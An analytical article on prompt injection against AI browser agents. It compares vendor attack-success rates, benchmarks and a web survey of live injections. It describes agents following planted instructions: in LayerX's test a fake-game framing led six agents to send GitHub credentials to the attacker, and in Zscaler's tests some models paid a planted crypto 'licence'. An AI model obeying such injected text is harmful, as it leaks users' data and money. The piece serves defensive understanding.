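In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 tries in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without the extension's safeguards, the attack success rate was 8.0%. The safeguards from the extension's first release lowered it only slightly, to 7.6%, and improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection.

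By May 2026, attacks in Anthropic's automated test almost never succeeded against the new Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had professional attackers look for new attacks in more complex web environments. The attackers developed these against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on several models in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. The system card for Opus 4.8 (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a new model) gives an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The new attacks were much stronger, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% does not mean that Claude had become easier to attack.

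The table shows how the figures have changed. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt in it succeeded.

| Model and date | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8.0% | not reported | 1.4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
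| Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The zeros are for auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. One part inspects each page for injected instructions before the model acts, and another blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode, even the older Opus 4.8 followed an injection in one of 1,290 attempts.

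Neither column describes every user's situation. Anthropic ran the last two tests in Claude Cowork, a product that can control a browser and always inspects pages for injections, so nobody uses it without safeguards. But some people use it without auto mode, and their risk presumably lies between the two columns. Anthropic's July and September results include no figure for that risk. They also include no utility or false-positive rate for auto mode, so they don't show how often it interrupts harmless tasks.

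More capable models were not always safer. In the July test without safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

In the September results, two kinds of safeguard also interacted oddly. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one blocks Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through a replacement model, 20 of them through Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of the 1,100 attempts, and roughly one in six of those attempts succeeded. In sessions that stayed with Fable 5.1, the rate was below 1%. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says all were in low-severity scenarios.

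### What a score of zero means

The news site The Decoder headlined its article on the July 2026 result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also cites OpenAI's December statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The headline is stronger than the test supports. The attackers found the September test's 110 scenarios by testing Opus 4.7, so they are not a random sample of possible attacks. Even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in July, but nobody revised the attacks to get past auto mode or the newer models. Auto mode therefore faced fixed attacks, and in earlier experiments several defences also had attack success rates near zero against fixed attacks before adaptive ones beat them. Anthropic warns in both system cards that fixed sets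 of attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

Anthropic also measures only how often a model follows an injected instruction. This measure leaves out attacks that use forged element labels, which Choi found still worked on Anthropic's extension with Opus 4.8.

Auto mode did stop attacks that had worked on the unprotected model in up to 81 of 129 scenarios, partly by checking actions, which an attacker cannot disguise as easily as text. A test with attacks adapted to auto mode would be much more informative than another test in which the same kind of attack never succeeds. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest model. Anthropic released its successor in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

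### Attempts, scenarios and patience

Injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 31.5% of attempts and, in the same runs, at least once in 62.8% of scenarios. If every attempt had had an independent 31.5% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. The real figure was lower because successes were concentrated. About half of the attempts worked in the scenarios where any did.

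The success rate that matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who puts one attack on a busy page cares about the rate per attempt. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.5% of them obey the injected text, the attack works on 50 agents. Someone who can keep trying to reach one particular company's agent cares about the chance that at least one of their attempts succeeds.

Models can also rank differently on the two rates. In a separate test from May, Claude controlled a computer through its screen and an automated attacker had 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios. Attempts succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 0.43% against Claude Mythos Preview, but the attacker succeeded at least once in one scenario with Opus 4.7 and in three with Mythos Preview.

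Safeguards can lower the share of attempts that succeed without lowering the number of scenarios broken. In the same test, they cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. Anthropic explains that the extra one came from a single success in 200 tries, so the increase isn't meaningful. Still, an attacker who kept trying would have broken about as many scenarios with these safeguards as without them. The browser safeguards worked much better, cutting broken scenarios from 81 to 5.

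In the screen test, attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded about 15 times as often as those against Opus 4.7. But in the browser test, 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that the professional attackers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, which gave every other model an advantage.

The November 2025 figure of 1.4% is hard to compare with any of these because it is the share of individual attacks that worked, out of those the model encountered. The attacker had 100 tries per environment, and we can't tell from this rate in how many environments at least one succeeded.

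### OpenAI's and Google's models

In a June 2026 article on the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat wrote that other companies' cards did not break down prompt injection by setting, such as coding or browsing. The closest cross-company comparison is a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, built from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. It covers coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen, but has no browser scenarios.

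In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. GPT-5.5 was about the same, at 20.8%. In September, Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, and the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other models had rates between 24% and 53%.

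Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but these figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. The test conditions did not obviously favour Claude. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran in their public versions, which may have included extra protection. Gray Swan also chose attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic left out the models that the competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attempts to those models.

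The choice of attacks still strongly affects the scores. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan's results had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the test so that older models could step in. OpenAI had reported that none of the human attacks from a public competition worked on GPT-5.6, but single attempts on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in the July benchmark. The two tests probably used different attacks.

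An adaptive attacker can succeed much more often. Kurakin and colleagues built one that broke 94 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the scenarios and goals also differed, so adaptation cannot account for the whole gap. They also report the nearest figure for Gemini 4, which is 34 of 100 for Gemini 4 Argon in a test of tools rather than web pages.

### What an injection can reach

Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which normally stops code on one site from reading what another site shows the user, such as a bank balance. An agent can read both sites, so an attacker who takes control of the agent may get around the rule.

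*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper from early 2026, found that in four of the seven browsers studied, an injection could let one site obtain another site's data. This finding concerns the damage a successful injection can do, whereas Anthropic's rates measure how often injections succeed. Users need to know both, because a browser where injections succeed 1% of the time but expose every account the user has open may be more dangerous than one where they succeed 5% of the time but the agent is confined to a single site.

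Such access can let an attacker steal login credentials. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the company LayerX attacked six browsers and extensions in June: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A malicious page led each agent to act as if it were in a game where normal rules did not apply. All six then copied login credentials from the user's account on GitHub, where programmers store code, and sent them to the attacker. None flagged this as a violation of its rules. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had put there for the test.

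According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, and Anthropic tried to fix it but its patch failed. LayerX also said that Perplexity closed the report without acting, and that the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Mascellino had asked the companies for their own accounts, but the article contains only LayerX's.

LayerX sells browser security and benefits when browsers look unsafe, which is a reason to be careful with its general warnings. The demonstration is no less convincing for that, because OpenAI evidently found something to fix. A more important limitation is that the article does not give the number of attempts, or the model and settings in each product. The result therefore does not contradict Anthropic's 0.5% rate, because that rate allows for some successful attacks and was measured on a different set.

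LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account, let users limit what the agent can access, and flag any page containing text that says the agent's usual rules no longer apply. The third measure would detect only one kind of story and would share the weaknesses of other detectors. The first two would apply regardless of the page's content. If the browser had asked before the agent opened the GitHub account, the user would have had a chance to stop the theft.

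### Searching the web for planted instructions

None of these tests measures how often an agent will encounter an injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The pages came from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, most of them variations on orders to disregard earlier instructions.

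The search of Common Crawl produced 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, for a total of 15,387.

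If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, false alarms would be a bigger problem than in the earlier calculation, which used one page in 1,000. The small detector from BrowseSafe++ has a false-positive rate of 1.35%, so it would raise about 1,700 false alarms for each injection it caught. The phrase search wrongly matched only about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, a false-positive rate below 0.001%, but more than half of the pages it matched were still harmless.

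The search keeps its false-positive rate this low by matching only specific wording, so it misses injections phrased differently. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses injections in images, most of those in other languages, and those that pages show only to AI agents. Common Crawl contains little from social media or from behind login pages, where agents do much of their work. The researchers therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

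They also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections and suggest that defenders concentrate on these. That would remove a lot of known text with little effort. But a search for known phrases will find similar text, so live injections as a whole are probably more varied.

### Who plants them, and why

Site owners had planted 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl archive. Another 17.6% were in material that others had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. Laboratory tests often assume an honest site with a malicious commenter. That was rare in this archive, although its shortage of social media pages must have lowered the share of injections found in comments.

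The injections' aims also differed from those in most laboratory tests. One injection can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop automated reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
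| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |
| Unclear, beyond replacing the model's task | 2,632 |

Most of these injections target the programs that collect web pages in bulk. A site owner who wants to keep a biography out of training data is hardly an attacker in the usual sense, but the text could still disrupt an agent reading the biography for a user. The 157 injections (about 1% of the total) that tried to make a model run commands, some of them destructive, are more worrying.

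Many of the injections would never reach a web agent. About half (7,887 of 15,387) were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but which are not part of the HTML, the accessibility tree or a screenshot. The researchers also counted every match in a header as a real injection without checking its context, because such phrases have no normal use there. Only 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, they found 236 that a person could see, 2,703 that the page concealed and 1,583 that had disappeared. The rest were on pages that did not load. An agent that works only from screenshots would have encountered at most a few hundred of the injections.

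Some injections stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had the injection then. This figure probably overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because a search on a single date is more likely to catch long-lived pages than ones that are online for only a week.

### How well the live injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four forms. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%. These rates agree well with the test by Chen and colleagues, in which injections, most of them live, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks before an automated attacker revised them.

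Page format mattered, as it had in earlier experiments, but in a different way. Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML. The researchers think HTML helped the models recognise hidden text because it shows how the page hides it. HTML pages were often too long for a model to process, which caused errors in 20.3% of runs, but excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. Although HTML can include more text that visitors don't see, converting a page to plain text may be worse because hidden text then looks like the rest of the page.

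The overall rate may also be too low because only one of the four forms included headers. If some of the 100 injections came from headers, the model did not receive them in the other three. The task was only to summarise, and whether a model writes nonsense in a summary may not predict whether it would do something worse, such as click a link.

Commercial models flagged the injection in 25.1% of runs. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. Chen and colleagues found the same failure on a much larger scale.

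### Pages that ask agents for money

Some live attackers have begun to target agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. Both attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings, a tactic Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

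One page imitated the documentation for a programming library. It told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also used the site to try to cheat human programmers. The other page impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told agents to treat it as the genuine site and rank it first.

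Zscaler tested its own agent on these pages with 26 different models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the false DeBank site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model made this mistake once Zscaler supplied the real site as a reference. Software could apply a similar check to payments by comparing the recipient with a list the user had approved.

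The four payments took place in Zscaler's own tests, and Mascellino names no victim of either campaign. Khodayari and colleagues counted planted text and did not look for losses. Such a loss would be hard to trace, because the user would see a small charge for a licence that the agent had apparently needed, and the bank would see a payment made by the user's own software.

The number of attacks may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite an analysis by Google that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025. Such attacks were so rare to begin with that they are still rare after a rise of that size. But the October 2025 archive shows the web before many people had agents that could spend their money.

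### Weak attacks in use, strong ones in the laboratory

Live injections mostly fail, while laboratory attackers often succeed against the same kinds of model. The live texts are usually fixed and written for any program that reads the page. Laboratory attackers often know the user's task and can revise their text after each failure, which in the test by Chen and colleagues turned mostly failing injections into mostly successful ones. Live injections therefore seem to fail more because attackers have made little effort so far than because agents resist them well. Attackers may have had little reason to try harder while few agents could reach anything valuable.

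Companies' figures and outside experiments can also seem further apart than they are. In Anthropic's July test, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 without safeguards. Chen and colleagues got the same model to make an unwanted change in 7.90% of the relevant tasks, counting a task if any of up to 64 tries worked. Counted by scenario, Anthropic's figure is 9 of 129, or 7.0%, so most of the apparent eightfold difference comes from what each team counted. The close match is partly luck, since Chen and colleagues revised their attacks against Sonnet 5 itself and Anthropic did not, and in Anthropic's September set attackers succeeded in only 2 of 110 scenarios.

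LayerX and Choi and colleagues both succeeded against products with their safeguards in place, which is harder to reconcile with attack success rates near zero. Each team used a kind of attack that the companies had apparently not prepared for. A company can test only the attacks it has collected or can generate, so its published rate is most informative about attackers who use similar methods. Against a new kind of attack, limits on what the agent can access matter more than that rate.
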